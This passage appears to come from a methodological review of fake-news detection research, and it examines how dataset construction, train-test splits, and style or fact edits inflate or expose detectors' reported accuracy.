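The title of their paper describes fake news as repetitive and closer to satire than to real news. The evidence for repetition is confusing, because the results list a higher ratio of different words for fake articles, which by the paper's own definition means a more varied vocabulary. Short texts also tend to have a higher ratio because they have less room to repeat words. The classifier separated fake from satirical articles with 67 per cent accuracy and fake from real ones with 71 per cent, but with 150 articles per test, that difference could easily be chance. The articles' titles are better evidence that fake news is closer to satire, with accuracies of 55 and 78 per cent respectively.

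Potthast and colleagues used Unmasking and reached the opposite conclusion, that fake news resembles real news more than either resembles satire. But their satire came from a separate collection, which could make it look more distinct than it is. The two versions of their paper also describe the curve for fake against real news differently. In the 2017 version it falls more slowly than the other curves, which by the paper's own rule would mean less similarity, but in the 2018 version it falls faster.

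Rashkin and colleagues labelled tens of thousands of articles by type of source. In the training data, each unreliable type came from a single site, with The Onion supplying all the satire, so a classifier could score well by recognising three websites and the habits of news agencies. The phrases it weighted most heavily suggest that it partly relied on this. "Washington" and "on monday" pointed to trusted news, "trump" and "breaking" to hoaxes, and "vaccines" and "syria" to propaganda. Its F1 of 0.65 on new sources is well above guessing, so it also learned some more general patterns, but these were still patterns in types of publication, because no one had checked the individual articles.

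Pérez-Rosas and colleagues came closer to labelling falsehood itself. For their short news items, the FakeNewsAMT dataset, they checked journalists' reports against other sources, then asked crowdworkers to write a false version of each on the same topic, at a similar length and in a journalistic style. This controls for topic much better than a list of outlets does, but professionals wrote all the true items and amateurs wrote all the false ones. In one pair, the true item reports that a games console will cost $299. The false one gives the price as $99, misspells "its" and includes the phrase "rush out and get yours today". Readability measures alone produced the 78 per cent, perhaps because they capture the difference between the two groups of writers. (The version published in 2018 gives a best figure of 76 per cent.) On celebrity stories, the same measures scored 50 per cent.

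The researchers used gossip-checking sites and other sources to judge whether each celebrity story was true. Some of the pairs they first found differed by little more than a negation, such as a report that Jennifer Aniston had fought with her husband and a report that she had not. They looked instead for pairs with more varied wording, and matched the story about the fight with one about the couple enjoying dinner. This made the collection more diverse, but it also removed the pairs of true and false stories that were written alike, which a style-based detector should fail to tell apart.

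The studies' findings also conflict on what fake news looks like. Horne and Adalı found less punctuation in fake articles, while Pérez-Rosas and colleagues found more in the fake items that crowdworkers wrote. Rashkin and colleagues found "I" about twice as often in unreliable news as in trusted news, but the SSRC essay reports that it is more common in fact-based articles. One would expect such reversals if each classifier had learned the habits of whoever supplied its examples.

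### Which classes, and compared with what

A reported score is easier to judge if the reader knows which two classes the detector separated and what a trivial rule would have scored on the same texts. The trivial rule's score depends on the measure as well as the data, and researchers do not always report the baseline that is hardest to beat.

Rashkin and colleagues also tested classifiers on statements that PolitiFact had rated, so the labels concerned truth. They put the three more truthful ratings in one class and the three less truthful ones in the other, and kept each speaker's statements in the same split of the data so that a classifier couldn't benefit from recognising the speaker. The best classifiers reached an F1 of 0.56, averaged over the two classes, compared with 0.39 for always choosing the more common class.

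That looks like a large improvement. But always choosing one class is a weak opponent on this measure, because the other class gets an F1 of zero. With 62 per cent of the statements in the truthful class, a coin flip would be expected to score

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2 \times 0.62 \times 0.5}{0.62 + 0.5} + \frac{2 \times 0.38 \times 0.5}{0.38 + 0.5}\right) \approx 0.49$$

Against the coin, the lead shrinks from 0.17 to 0.07.

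## Testing on unseen publishers, topics and periods

A detector's score also depends on how researchers divide the articles into training and test sets. Most divide them at random, so articles from the same publisher, and often about the same event, end up in both sets. In practice, a detector is used on articles from publishers and about subjects and events that were not in its training data, and its accuracy on these articles can be much lower.

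### Why a random split flatters a detector

In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) measured how accurately a model could classify articles by recognising their publishers. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on titles and article texts from the NELA-GT-2018 collection, which labels each article according to its publisher's reliability. With a random split, the model reached 96.9 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. They then shuffled the labels among the publishers, so that the labels no longer reflected reliability, and trained the model again. Its accuracy fell only to 95.0 per cent.

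A model can do well on shuffled labels only by learning which publisher has which label. That alone gives 95 per cent, so the original 96.9 per cent is little evidence that the model learned anything about unreliable news.

Shared events can help a model in the same way. The collection has more than 100 articles about a North American trade agreement, from over 60 sites, all published on two days in October 2018. If most of the training articles about an event have the same label, a model can apply that label to the test articles about it. Some collections also contain duplicate articles. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found that when the ISOT collection was split at random, 19 per cent of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. But removing the copies lowered F1 by less than 0.01, so they were not the main reason for the high scores on ISOT.

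Stricter splits keep a whole group of articles out of training:

| Split by | Kept out of training | What a lower score can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Everything by the test publishers | Reliance on outlet names and house style |
| Topic | Everything on the test subjects | Reliance on subject words, or on cues that work only for some subjects |
| Date | Everything after a cut-off date | Reliance on particular events and people in the news |
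| Dataset | An entire collection | Reliance on how one team found and labelled its texts |

### Unseen publishers

When Zhou and colleagues kept the test publishers out of training, RoBERTa's average accuracy fell from 96.9 to 80.4 per cent. Over five divisions of the publishers, accuracy ranged from below 60 per cent to above 90. The model did best on sites whose articles resembled those of training sites with the same label. Zhou and colleagues expect new unreliable sites to differ from old ones, so they think accuracy in practice may be nearer the bottom of this range.

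They also explain that this split matters most for publisher-level labels. A platform can use a list to block sites it already knows are unreliable, so a detector is only useful for sites that nobody has rated yet.

In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers repeated the comparison on the following year's collection, NELA-GT-2019. They left out publishers rated "mixed" and balanced the two remaining classes. Their simple baseline was a logistic regression, the same kind of weighted sum as in the Eastmere example, applied to the frequencies of words and short phrases. They compared it with DistilBERT, a small Transformer language model that they fine-tuned on the same articles.

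| Model | Random split | Separate publishers | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.8% | 74.5% | 9.3 points |
| DistilBERT | 91.3% | 75.4% | 15.9 points |

DistilBERT leads by 7.6 points with a random split but by only 0.9 points with separate publishers, which is too small to mean much when the test articles come in clusters from the same sites. Most of DistilBERT's advantage therefore came from recognising publishers better. The logistic regression also recognised publishers. Its ten most important features on the random split included the names of the news agencies AP and TASS and the website Natural News.

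DistilBERT's errors also shifted towards missing unreliable articles. It missed 9 per cent of them with the random split but 35 per cent with separate publishers. A developer who had set the threshold on the random split would have expected fewer misses.

About 75 per cent is still well above guessing, so both models learned something that unreliable publishers have in common. But the test articles were also labelled by publisher, so the result doesn't show that the models can distinguish a publisher's false articles from its true ones.

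### Later articles

Splitting the data by date has revealed little, although it resembles real use, where a detector always judges articles written after its training. Zhou and colleagues tested their 2018 models on each month of 2019 and found no clear relation between accuracy and the length of the gap. Verma trained on the earlier part of ISOT and tested on the latest articles. Adjusted for the different share of fake articles, F1 was 0.991, the same as with a random split.

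House style probably explains this. Reuters wrote in much the same way in late 2017 as in 2016, so a model that relies on Reuters' style passes a date test easily. Zhou and colleagues still recommend the split, because a longer gap or an event as large as the Covid-19 pandemic could have more effect. A good result on later articles by the same publishers is almost no evidence of how well a model will work on new publishers.

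### Unseen topics

Verma also split ISOT by its subject tags, training mainly on political news and testing on world news and a few smaller categories. A simple classifier based on word frequencies still caught 95 per cent of the fake articles, compared with 99 per cent on the random split. But the share of true articles it wrongly flagged rose from 0.6 to 5.5 per cent. Because only 12 per cent of the articles in the new test were fake, those false alarms lowered precision from 0.99 to 0.70.

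DistilBERT did far worse. Its F1 fell from 0.999 to 0.26, barely above the 0.21 that flagging every article would score. It flagged 77 per cent of the true articles. A better threshold would have raised F1 to 0.80, but finding it requires labelled articles on the new topics. The usual safeguard is a validation set, which developers set aside for choosing between versions of a model. DistilBERT scored 0.9995 on it, so the problem did not show, because its articles covered the same topics as the training set.

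Even this test was lenient, because the classifiers could still use the house style of Reuters, which wrote every true article in both the training and test sets.

Pérez-Rosas and colleagues tested on unseen topics with much better matched texts, the short news items and the false versions that crowdworkers had written of them. They trained on five subjects and tested on the sixth, with 40 true and 40 false items per subject. The table gives the accuracy for three sets of features.

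| Subject left out | Readability | LIWC | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91% | 73% | 75% |
| Technology | 90% | 62% | 80% |
| Education | 84% | 68% | 84% |
| Entertainment | 61% | 70% | 75% |
| Business | 53% | 76% | 85% |
| Sports | 51% | 73% | 81% |
| *Average* | *72%* | *70%* | *80%* |
| *Random split* | *78%* | *70%* | *74%* |

The readability features worked much better on some subjects than on others. Judging from the published scores, the classifier labelled nearly every business item false, including about 37 of the 40 true ones. A reading difficulty typical of journalists writing on one subject may be unusual on another. The LIWC word categories scored lower on average but varied less between subjects.

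The combined features did better on unseen subjects than with a random split, even though random splits usually overstate a detector's performance. Each true story is paired with a false version, which may explain this. A random split can put the true story in the training set and the false one in the test set. The classifier has then learned to associate their shared names and subject words with truth, which pushes it towards the wrong answer, so the split can understate its performance. Leaving out a whole subject avoids this by keeping each pair together.

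With 80 items per subject, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 11 points, so only the largest differences between subjects are reliable.

Larger samples show that the cues can reverse. *Variation between credible and non-credible news across topics* (Francis, 2024) compared 41,172 articles on the economy, entertainment, health, science and sports. Each article was labelled according to its publisher's rating. Six publishers were rated credible (including Reuters and CBC) and seven non-credible (including Breitbart and the satirical site The Beaverton). A program counted 66 grammatical features in the first 400 words of each article.

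Verbs of speaking, such as "say" and "claim", were much more common in credible economic news, by 1.20 standard deviations, the largest difference in the study. They were also more common in credible health news (by 0.67), but in sports they were more common in non-credible articles. Adjectives were more common in non-credible economic news (by 0.71) but in credible sports news (by 0.43). Credible articles were more narrative than non-credible ones on the economy but less so on health. Emphatic words were more common in credible news on health, science and sports.

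Francis concludes that developers should adapt detectors to each topic, which would help if the topics cause the differences. But the data include only 13 publishers, so some reversals may occur because different publishers supplied most of the articles on different topics. In that case, a detector adapted to each topic would learn the house styles of that topic's main publishers.

### Other datasets

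Moving to another dataset changes the publishers, topics, dates and labelling method together, and usually produces the largest fall in performance. *Towards universal methods for fake news detection* (2022) reports that models trained on one of five public collections performed much worse on another. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues trained classifiers on the crowdworkers' items and tested them on celebrity stories. The classifiers using readability features and those using the combined features both scored 51 per cent, because they labelled almost everything true. Those using LIWC features scored 61 per cent.

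Verma's ISOT models did little better on LIAR, a collection of short claims from PolitiFact. Their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing, and none was as accurate as always answering "real". ISOT's articles average 415 words and LIAR's claims only 18, so, as Verma acknowledges, the failure could come from the change in length as well as the change in source.

### The choice of comparison texts

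A detector's score can also change when the misinformation stays the same and only the texts it is compared with are different. Fridman, Boyles and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Misinformation About Unproven Cancer Treatments on Social Media*, looked for simple cues that patients could spot themselves. They collected cues from 88 earlier papers and tested them on 13,046 posts on X that promoted unproven treatments, such as alkaline diets.

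They compared these posts with 32,745 posts about the same therapies that did not contain misinformation and 6,782 posts by cancer centres. A set of seven cues separated misinformation from the cancer centres' posts with 73 per cent accuracy. The same cues were 50 per cent accurate, no better than chance, at separating it from the other posts about the same therapies. The table shows how common six of the cues were.

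| Cue | Misinformation | Other posts on the same therapies | Cancer centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 53% | 60% | 97% |
| Hashtag | 18% | 26% | 64% |
| Number | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Certainty | 12% | 9% | 3% |
| Absolute words, such as "never" | 21% | 22% | 9% |
| Tentative words | 32% | 34% | 27% |

In every row, the misinformation is closer to the other posts on the same therapies than to the cancer centres' posts. Links alone nearly reproduce the gap in accuracy. Suppose that a program flags every post without a link. It catches 47 per cent of the misinformation in either comparison. But it wrongly flags only 3 per cent of the cancer centres' posts, compared with 40 per cent of the others. With equal numbers of posts in each class, its accuracy would be

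$$\frac{47 + 97}{2} = 72\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{47 + 60}{2} \approx 53\%$$

Cancer centres use X to send readers to their own web pages, so almost all their posts have a link. The rule mostly separates institutions from individuals.

Fridman and colleagues point out that the comparison within the same therapies had noisier labels. A language model assigned most of them, and it agreed with a human coder on 83 per cent of a sample. This noise lowers scores, but not by enough to explain an accuracy of 50 per cent. If the cues were really right 73 per cent of the time and the labelling errors were unrelated to them, the measured accuracy would be about 65 per cent.

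The 73 per cent may also be only seven points above what a classifier would score by labelling every post as misinformation. Misinformation made up 66 per cent of the posts in that comparison, and the test set may have kept the same proportions.

The right comparison depends on who will use the detector. Someone reading posts about apricot seeds as a cancer cure has to choose between different posts by members of the public, since a cancer centre's posts already have its name on them. For that reader, the 50 per cent result is the relevant one, and it gives little support to the researchers' advice to be wary of confident posts and of numbers without references.

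### The strongest evidence for style

In *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection*, Hoy and Koulouri (2025) make the best case that style carries over to new data. They accept that large training sets label articles by publisher, and ask which features still work on articles that fact-checkers rated individually.

The training set contained about 21,000 articles from the 2020 and 2021 NELA collections, half from reliable and half from unreliable publishers, with a limit on the number from each publisher. The test articles were pages shared on Facebook and rated by an outside fact-checking organisation, 5,355 as false and 798 as true. Each test used 500 false and 500 true articles.

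Hoy and Koulouri compared word-based methods with five sets of style features, such as punctuation, parts of speech and sentiment. They then added four signs of how a site earns money or attracts traffic: its numbers of advertisements, links to other sites, links to Facebook and links to Twitter. The table gives the best results of each kind, along with those of the two fine-tuned language models.

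| Method | Accuracy on NELA | Accuracy on Facebook pages | False pages caught | True pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 100% | 68% | 82% | 47% |
| Word frequencies | 99% | 70% | 78% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 100% | 71% | 95% | 53% |
| Style only | 89% | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| Style and money signs | 94% | 75% | 77% | 28% |

The methods that did best on NELA did worst on the Facebook pages. Style features gave more balanced results than Llama, a language model that caught almost all the false pages but flagged more than half of the true ones as false. Adding the money signs to the same style features, with the same learning method, raised accuracy from 70 to 75 per cent.

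The lead over the language models is narrower than it looks in the table. Hoy and Koulouri tried 30 combinations of style features and learning methods, and the table shows the one that did best on the test data. Others scored as low as 57 per cent. The margin of error on 1,000 pages is nearly 3 points, so the difference between 73 and 71 per cent could be chance. Llama 3.2-1B is also a very small model, so its result is weak evidence about larger ones. A shorter list of 33 features reached 76 per cent, but the researchers chose those features partly by how well they worked on a sample of the Facebook pages, which makes that test less independent.

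Still, a classifier that learned only from publisher-level labels got three-quarters of individually checked pages right. This is better evidence than any test that uses publisher-level labels for both training and testing. It shows that false pages on Facebook tend to look like pages from unreliable publishers.

It doesn't show that the classifier can detect falsity. The number of advertisements depends on the website, so it would be the same for a true article and a false one on the same site. The style features also describe more than the article, because Hoy and Koulouri analysed all the text on each page, which can include menus and promotional text. In describing their method, they don't mention removing publishers that appear in both collections, so the classifier may have been trained on some of the test sites.

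Comparing true and false articles from the same publishers would settle the question. The closest test used the partisan articles in the BuzzFeed-Webis corpus, where style-based detection did barely better than flagging articles at random. Both detectors would probably miss a false report written in calm prose on a site with few advertisements.

### A protocol for testing before use

These results suggest an order for the tests, from cheap to expensive:

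1. Remove duplicate articles, then train once with the publishers' labels shuffled. If the score barely falls, ignore all results from random splits.
2. Split by publisher at least five times, with different publishers in the test set each time. Record the worst result as well as the average.
3. Split by topic while still keeping the publishers separate, and look at each topic's result individually.
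4. Train on older articles and test on the newest, again with separate publishers.
5. Fix the model and its threshold. Then test once on texts that another team collected and that fact-checkers rated individually. The true texts should be of the kind the detector will meet in use.

A detector that fails at one step doesn't need to go on to the next. The share of fake articles should be the same at every step, or the researcher should adjust for the difference, as Verma did. Otherwise a change in that share can look like a loss of skill.

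Researchers have no agreed limit for how large a drop is acceptable. The raw drop is a poor guide, because a detector with an inflated score has further to fall. DistilBERT fell much further than logistic regression on NELA-GT-2019 and ended up in the same place. It is more useful to ask how much of the detector's lead over a trivial rule disappears:

$$\text{share of lead lost} = \frac{\text{score on random split} - \text{score on strict test}}{\text{score on random split} - \text{score of trivial rule}}$$

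A sensible rule of thumb is to stop if any strict test removes more than half of the lead. On Hoy and Koulouri's figures, fine-tuned BERT would fail because it lost (100 − 68) ÷ (100 − 50), or 64 per cent, of its lead. Style with money signs would pass because it lost (94 − 75) ÷ (94 − 50), or 43 per cent. RoBERTa would pass on its average over unseen publishers, where it lost 35 per cent, but fail on its worst division, where it lost more than three-quarters.

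A detector that passes these tests may still be too inaccurate to deploy when few pages are false. If 1 per cent of pages were false, fewer than 3 in 100 of the pages flagged by the detector that used style and money signs would be false.

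## Testing by changing only the style or only the facts

Even the strictest split compares different articles by different writers, so style and facts vary together. Researchers can separate the two by making two edited versions of the same article, changing only the facts in one and only the style in the other.

| Edit | Detector that responds to falsity | Detector that responds to style |
|---|---|---|
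| True facts made false, style kept | Verdict changes | Verdict stays the same |
| Style changed, facts kept | Verdict stays the same | Verdict changes |

A detector has to pass both the test that changes only the facts and the test that changes only the style. A program that calls every text real would pass the style test because its verdict never changes, but it wouldn't detect any misinformation.

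### Equal features, equal scores

The case for the first arm is a short piece of logic. A style-based classifier reduces a text *x* to a list of measurements, φ(*x*), and computes a score *f* from that list alone. For any two texts *a* and *b*,

$$\varphi(a) = \varphi(b) \;\Rightarrow\; f(\varphi(a)) = f(\varphi(b))$$

If two texts have identical style features but one is true and the other false, a classifier that uses only those features gives both the same label, so it gets exactly one right. Its accuracy over any number of such pairs is 50 per cent, and changing its weights or threshold or adding training data would not improve it.

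Such pairs are easy to make, as the Eastmere lead readings of 4 and 40 micrograms showed.

The argument holds strictly only for detectors that use a fixed list of features. A fine-tuned language model works from the words themselves, so it may score "4" and "40" differently. But its training labels only show how fake articles tend to read. They contain nothing about Eastmere's water, so they give the model no basis for scoring the false version higher, unless it learned the relevant fact from the text it was first trained on. Experiments are needed to measure how much this helps in practice.

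### Changing the facts

In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested the classifier that comes with Grover, a language model trained on news. They first fine-tuned the classifier on examples of each kind of edit, so it had a fair chance to learn what the edits looked like.

The first edit reversed statements in New York Times articles. A program deleted some occurrences of "not" and "no" at random and added the same number where another language model, GPT-2, scored them as most plausible. One change turned a senator's remark that something was federal law into a remark that it was not.

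For the second test, Grover extended CNN articles by answering a question about each one. Annotators discarded the 29 per cent of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false. Grover therefore wrote both the true and the false answers, in response to the same kind of request.

| Classes separated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original articles from articles with 2 negations changed | 53% |
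| Original articles from articles with 6 negations changed | 65% |
| Original articles from articles with 10 negations changed | 65% |
| True machine-written answers from false ones | 71% |
| Human-written answers from machine-written ones | 83% |
| Human-written articles from articles with one machine-written sentence | 95% |

The last row shows that the classifier could find a single machine-written sentence in a long article, so general weakness doesn't explain why it could hardly tell whether an article's statements had been reversed. Even the 65 per cent may partly reflect awkward phrasing, since inserting three or five negations and deleting as many is likely to leave some odd sentences.

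The 71 per cent on true and false answers is clearly better than the 51 per cent from always choosing the larger class, but some of that lead comes from length. An answer counted as false if it contained at least one false statement, so false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that used only length scored 56 per cent. On false answers of up to ten words, Grover's accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

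Two volunteers tried the same task on about 100 examples. One worked from the text alone, as Grover did, and reached an F1 of 0.68, close to Grover's 0.71. The other could look things up and reached 0.84. One person in each condition is weak evidence, but the gap is in the direction the equal-features argument predicts.

The negation test is harder than it should be because some of its "false" articles are not false. People who read the articles with two changed negations, which the researchers had highlighted, recognised 59 per cent of the edited ones. Schuster and colleagues examined the edited articles that people had missed and found that the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60 per cent of them. Nobody could have classified the rest correctly except by luck.

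*SOK* describes a test with more thorough edits. The test used a neural network that Nasir and colleagues published in 2021 and trained on ISOT, the collection whose true articles all come from Reuters. The network classified 99.5 per cent of ISOT's articles correctly. The researchers then collected 100 excerpts from Reuters and 100 from The New York Times, all published in 2023 or earlier. They falsified half of each set by changing names and statistics and negating verbs, while keeping each outlet's tone.

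Accuracy on the half-falsified sets was 51 per cent for Reuters and 49 per cent for The New York Times. A classifier that treats edited and unedited excerpts alike will be right about half the time, whether it calls most of them real or most of them fake. With 100 excerpts in a set, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the results are compatible with a weak response to the edits but not a strong one.

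The error rates reported with these accuracies are less trustworthy. They would mean that the network labelled every true Reuters excerpt in the half-falsified set fake, although it had labelled about 73 per cent of the Reuters excerpts real before any editing.

### Changing the style

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024) ran the best-known test of changing only the style. They trained detectors on PolitiFact and GossipCop, the two halves of FakeNewsNet, and on LUN, a collection of trusted news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda that Rashkin and colleagues assembled. They then used a language model to rewrite the real test articles in the style of a tabloid and the fake ones in the style of a mainstream outlet.

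The table gives the scores of a fine-tuned RoBERTa as F1 averaged over the two classes, in per cent. The classes were equal in size, so random guessing would score about 50. The last column uses the share-of-lead formula, with random guessing as the trivial rule.

| Collection | Original articles | Restyled articles | Loss | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.4 | 76.2 | 11.2 | 30% |
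| GossipCop | 74.1 | 71.0 | 3.1 | 13% |
| LUN | 82.1 | 52.5 | 29.7 | 92% |

The other nine trained detectors followed the same pattern, losing 9 to 15 points on PolitiFact, 3 to 6 on GossipCop, and 13 to 32 on LUN. DualEmo, which takes emotion features as an extra input, lost more than any other trained detector on both PolitiFact and GossipCop. The largest loss in the study was 38 points on LUN, by LLaMA2-13B, a general language model that Wu and colleagues used without training it for the task. Its score fell to 33, well below what guessing would score, so the restyling had reversed many of its verdicts.

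Wu and colleagues attribute the heavy losses on LUN to the distinctive styles of its publishers and types of fake news. The small losses on GossipCop are harder to interpret. One reason may be that celebrity stories often have a tabloid tone whether they are true or not, which would give a detector fewer differences in style to learn from.

A second experiment suggests that GossipCop detectors do depend on tone, specifically on whether it is positive or negative. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) changed the same test articles to make the real ones negative and the fake ones positive. RoBERTa's score fell from 81.3 to 59.8 on PolitiFact and from 74.1 to 58.0 on GossipCop. The GossipCop drop was about five times as large as when Wu and colleagues changed the publisher's style.

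*MANTIS* (2026) compared changes to writing style, emotion, and framing (as public information or as a bid for engagement). On GossipCop, one language model used as the detector misclassified 165 articles under exactly one of these three kinds of change, after classifying the originals correctly. The change was to style for 41 of these articles, emotion for 42 and framing for 82. A test that makes only one kind of change will therefore miss many articles whose verdict depends on their presentation.

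### Neutral wording

Tahmasebi and colleagues expected positive wording to make articles look real and negative wording to make them look fake. To test this, they created positive, negative and neutral versions of every test article and counted how often the verdict from LLaMA-3.1-8B, another general language model, changed from right to wrong.

| Collection and new tone | Fake articles: caught before, missed now | Real articles: passed before, flagged now |
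|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, positive | 4 of 22 | 12 of 44 |
| PolitiFact, negative | 2 of 22 | 13 of 45 |
| PolitiFact, neutral | 10 of 22 | 5 of 45 |
| GossipCop, positive | 26 of 267 | 260 of 633 |
| GossipCop, negative | 34 of 267 | 299 of 633 |
| GossipCop, neutral | 128 of 267 | 81 of 633 |

The amount of emotion made the difference. Almost half of the fake articles that the model had caught passed as real once their tone was neutral, while either kind of emotional wording made it flag many more true articles. This is direct evidence that a false story can escape style-based detection because its prose is calm. True statements that mislead are the other half of the problem, and they need a separate test because neither arm of the experiment covers them.

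Restyling can also make a detector's confidence misleading. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) measured calibration error, roughly the average gap between how confident a program is and how often it is right, in language models that had no training for the task. Sensational and emotional rewrites raised the error by at least 0.22 in every combination of model and collection, while objective and neutral ones never raised it by more than 0.10. This is probably because sensational rewrites all share an alarmist tone, which removes the differences the model used to separate the classes.

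That study also found that objective and neutral rewrites slightly improved accuracy on GossipCop, whereas Tahmasebi and colleagues found that neutral rewrites reduced F1 on the same dataset from 54 to 49. The effect of neutral wording therefore seems to depend on the model or on how the rewriting is done. In both studies, emotional wording pushed verdicts towards "fake".

### What a detector learns when style gives the answer away

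Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, report far larger losses, with accuracies below 10 per cent, but from a different kind of test. They used a language model to plant a shortcut in the training data, for instance by giving false items one tone and true items another. They then reversed the pairing in the test data, so a detector that relied entirely on the planted cue would get every test item wrong.

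Detectors trained on such data came close to this. One of them added a small trainable classifier to BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, and left BERT itself unchanged. Its accuracy over 16 datasets averaged 78 per cent under normal conditions, 9 per cent when the planted cue was sentiment or formality, and 7 per cent when the cue was simple or complex vocabulary. Because the cue indicated the wrong answer in these tests, 7 per cent accuracy means that the detector's answer matched the cue about 93 per cent of the time.

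The detectors had in effect learned to classify sentiment. After training on data with planted sentiment, labelled only as true or false, one of them became up to 27 per cent more accurate at classifying the sentiment of texts from two unrelated collections.

The experiment shows that training won't favour truth over style when style predicts the labels equally well. These figures do not predict how restyling affects a detector in normal use, because accuracy changed only slightly when Wan and colleagues used the same rewritten texts without the planted pairing.

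Real collections contain weaker versions of such pairings. Wan and colleagues also ran a test with unedited texts, choosing which ones to train on so that sentiment and truth went together in training but not in testing. On Pheme, a collection of Twitter rumours, the accuracy of a similar detector built on another model, DeBERTa, fell from 90 to 31 per cent. On some other collections it hardly changed.

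### Bias against machine-written text

Nearly all these tests use a language model for the rewriting, and the model's typical wording may also affect the detector's verdict. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) measured how large such an effect can be. They trained detectors on true and false articles written by people and false articles written by ChatGPT, then tested them on true GossipCop articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased.

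The larger version of RoBERTa classified 81 per cent of the original true articles as real, but only 24 per cent of the machine-paraphrased ones. Annotators had found a sample of the paraphrases about as readable and authentic-looking as the originals. Every machine-written item in the training data was fake, so the model learned to associate machine writing with fakery. When Su and colleagues added paraphrased true articles to the training data, RoBERTa classified 91 per cent of such articles as real. It also detected 84 per cent of the human-written fake articles, up from 78 per cent.

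*Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) found that detectors trained only on human-written news still caught machine-written fake news more easily than human-written fake news, so the mix of training data doesn't fully explain the difference. Detectors trained only on machine-written fakes did worse on human-written ones.

In another setting the bias was reversed. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, used a classifier that separated true personal stories from invented ones with 78 per cent accuracy. They selected stories that it had classified correctly with high confidence, then had people and a language model rewrite them to try to reverse its verdicts. The classifier still identified 47 per cent of the invented stories as invented after people rewrote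 them, but only 9 per cent after the language model did.

The language model was much worse at the opposite task, making true stories look invented. The classifier still recognised 96 per cent of them as true. Machine rewriting apparently made the classifier more likely to label a story true, whatever the purpose of the rewrite. The comparison with people is slightly uneven, because the researchers dropped the 70 human rewrites that had drifted furthest from the original meaning but kept all of the machine's.

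A restyling experiment should include a control in which the same model paraphrases each article without changing its tone. Otherwise, part of any fall in accuracy may come from the detector reacting to machine wording. A bias against machine wording also directly harms honest writers, many of whom now edit with language models.

### Training on several versions of each article

The obvious repair is to train a detector on restyled articles too. Wu and colleagues built such a detector, called SheepDog. For each training article a language model writes one version in a sober style and one in a sensational style. RoBERTa then processes all three, and training minimises the loss

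$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(\hat{y}, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{KL}(\hat{y}_{R}, \hat{y}) + \text{KL}(\hat{y}_{F}, \hat{y})\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}$$

Here *y* is the article's label, and ŷ is the pair of probabilities that the detector gives to "real" and "fake" for the original. The symbols with *R* and *F* are its probabilities for the sober and sensational versions, respectively. The first term, cross-entropy, is large when the prediction for the original is wrong. The middle term uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more, so it penalises the detector when its predictions change with the style. The last term trains the detector to predict reasons, supplied by a language model, for calling an article fake, such as a lack of credible sources.

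| F1 on restyled articles | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 76.2 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| SheepDog | 81.0 | 74.5 | 85.6 |
| SheepDog without restyled training articles | 76.7 | 71.0 | 53.3 |
| SheepDog without the reasons | 80.7 | 73.7 | 84.8 |

SheepDog recovered all of RoBERTa's loss on GossipCop and LUN and about two-fifths of it on PolitiFact. Nearly all of the gain came from the restyled articles. On unedited articles, SheepDog matched or beat RoBERTa in all three collections. However, GPT-3.5 wrote the restyled articles for both training and testing, so SheepDog may have partly adapted to that model's way of rewriting.

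SheepDog's training transferred poorly to other changes. When Tahmasebi and colleagues made real articles negative and fake ones positive, SheepDog still lost 11 points on PolitiFact and 6 on GossipCop. On a fully neutral version of GossipCop, its F1 fell to 39.6, compared with 70.4 for DeBERTa without any such training, and it flagged 93 per cent of the real articles as fake. This is surprising, because SheepDog's training had included articles in a neutral tone.

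*MANTIS* extends the idea to six versions of each article and trains on whichever version the detector currently handles worst:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\ell(\text{original}) + (1-\lambda)\max_{v}\,\ell(v)$$

The loss ℓ is high when the detector gives the correct label a low probability, and λ, set at about 0.7, controls how much weight the original gets. The main measure is the share of correct verdicts that at least one of the three kinds of change overturns. On GossipCop this share was 5.1 per cent for the new detector and 8.6 per cent for SheepDog. On PolitiFact it was 7.5 per cent for the new detector and 8.6 per cent for the best earlier method, a difference of about one article. The test used the same kinds of change as the training, so it shows little about how the detector would handle other kinds.

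### Neutralising the tone first

Tahmasebi and colleagues built a detector called AdSent. A language model rewrites every article in a neutral tone, both for training and in use, and a fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B classifies the rewritten version. If all articles have the same tone, the classifier can't learn to depend on it.

AdSent scored 87.8 on neutral PolitiFact articles and 78.3 on neutral GossipCop articles. On the PolitiFact articles that Wu and colleagues restyled, AdSent scored 84 to 88 and SheepDog scored 80 to 82. But AdSent uses a far larger language model than SheepDog, so the comparison doesn't show how much of AdSent's lead comes from neutralising.

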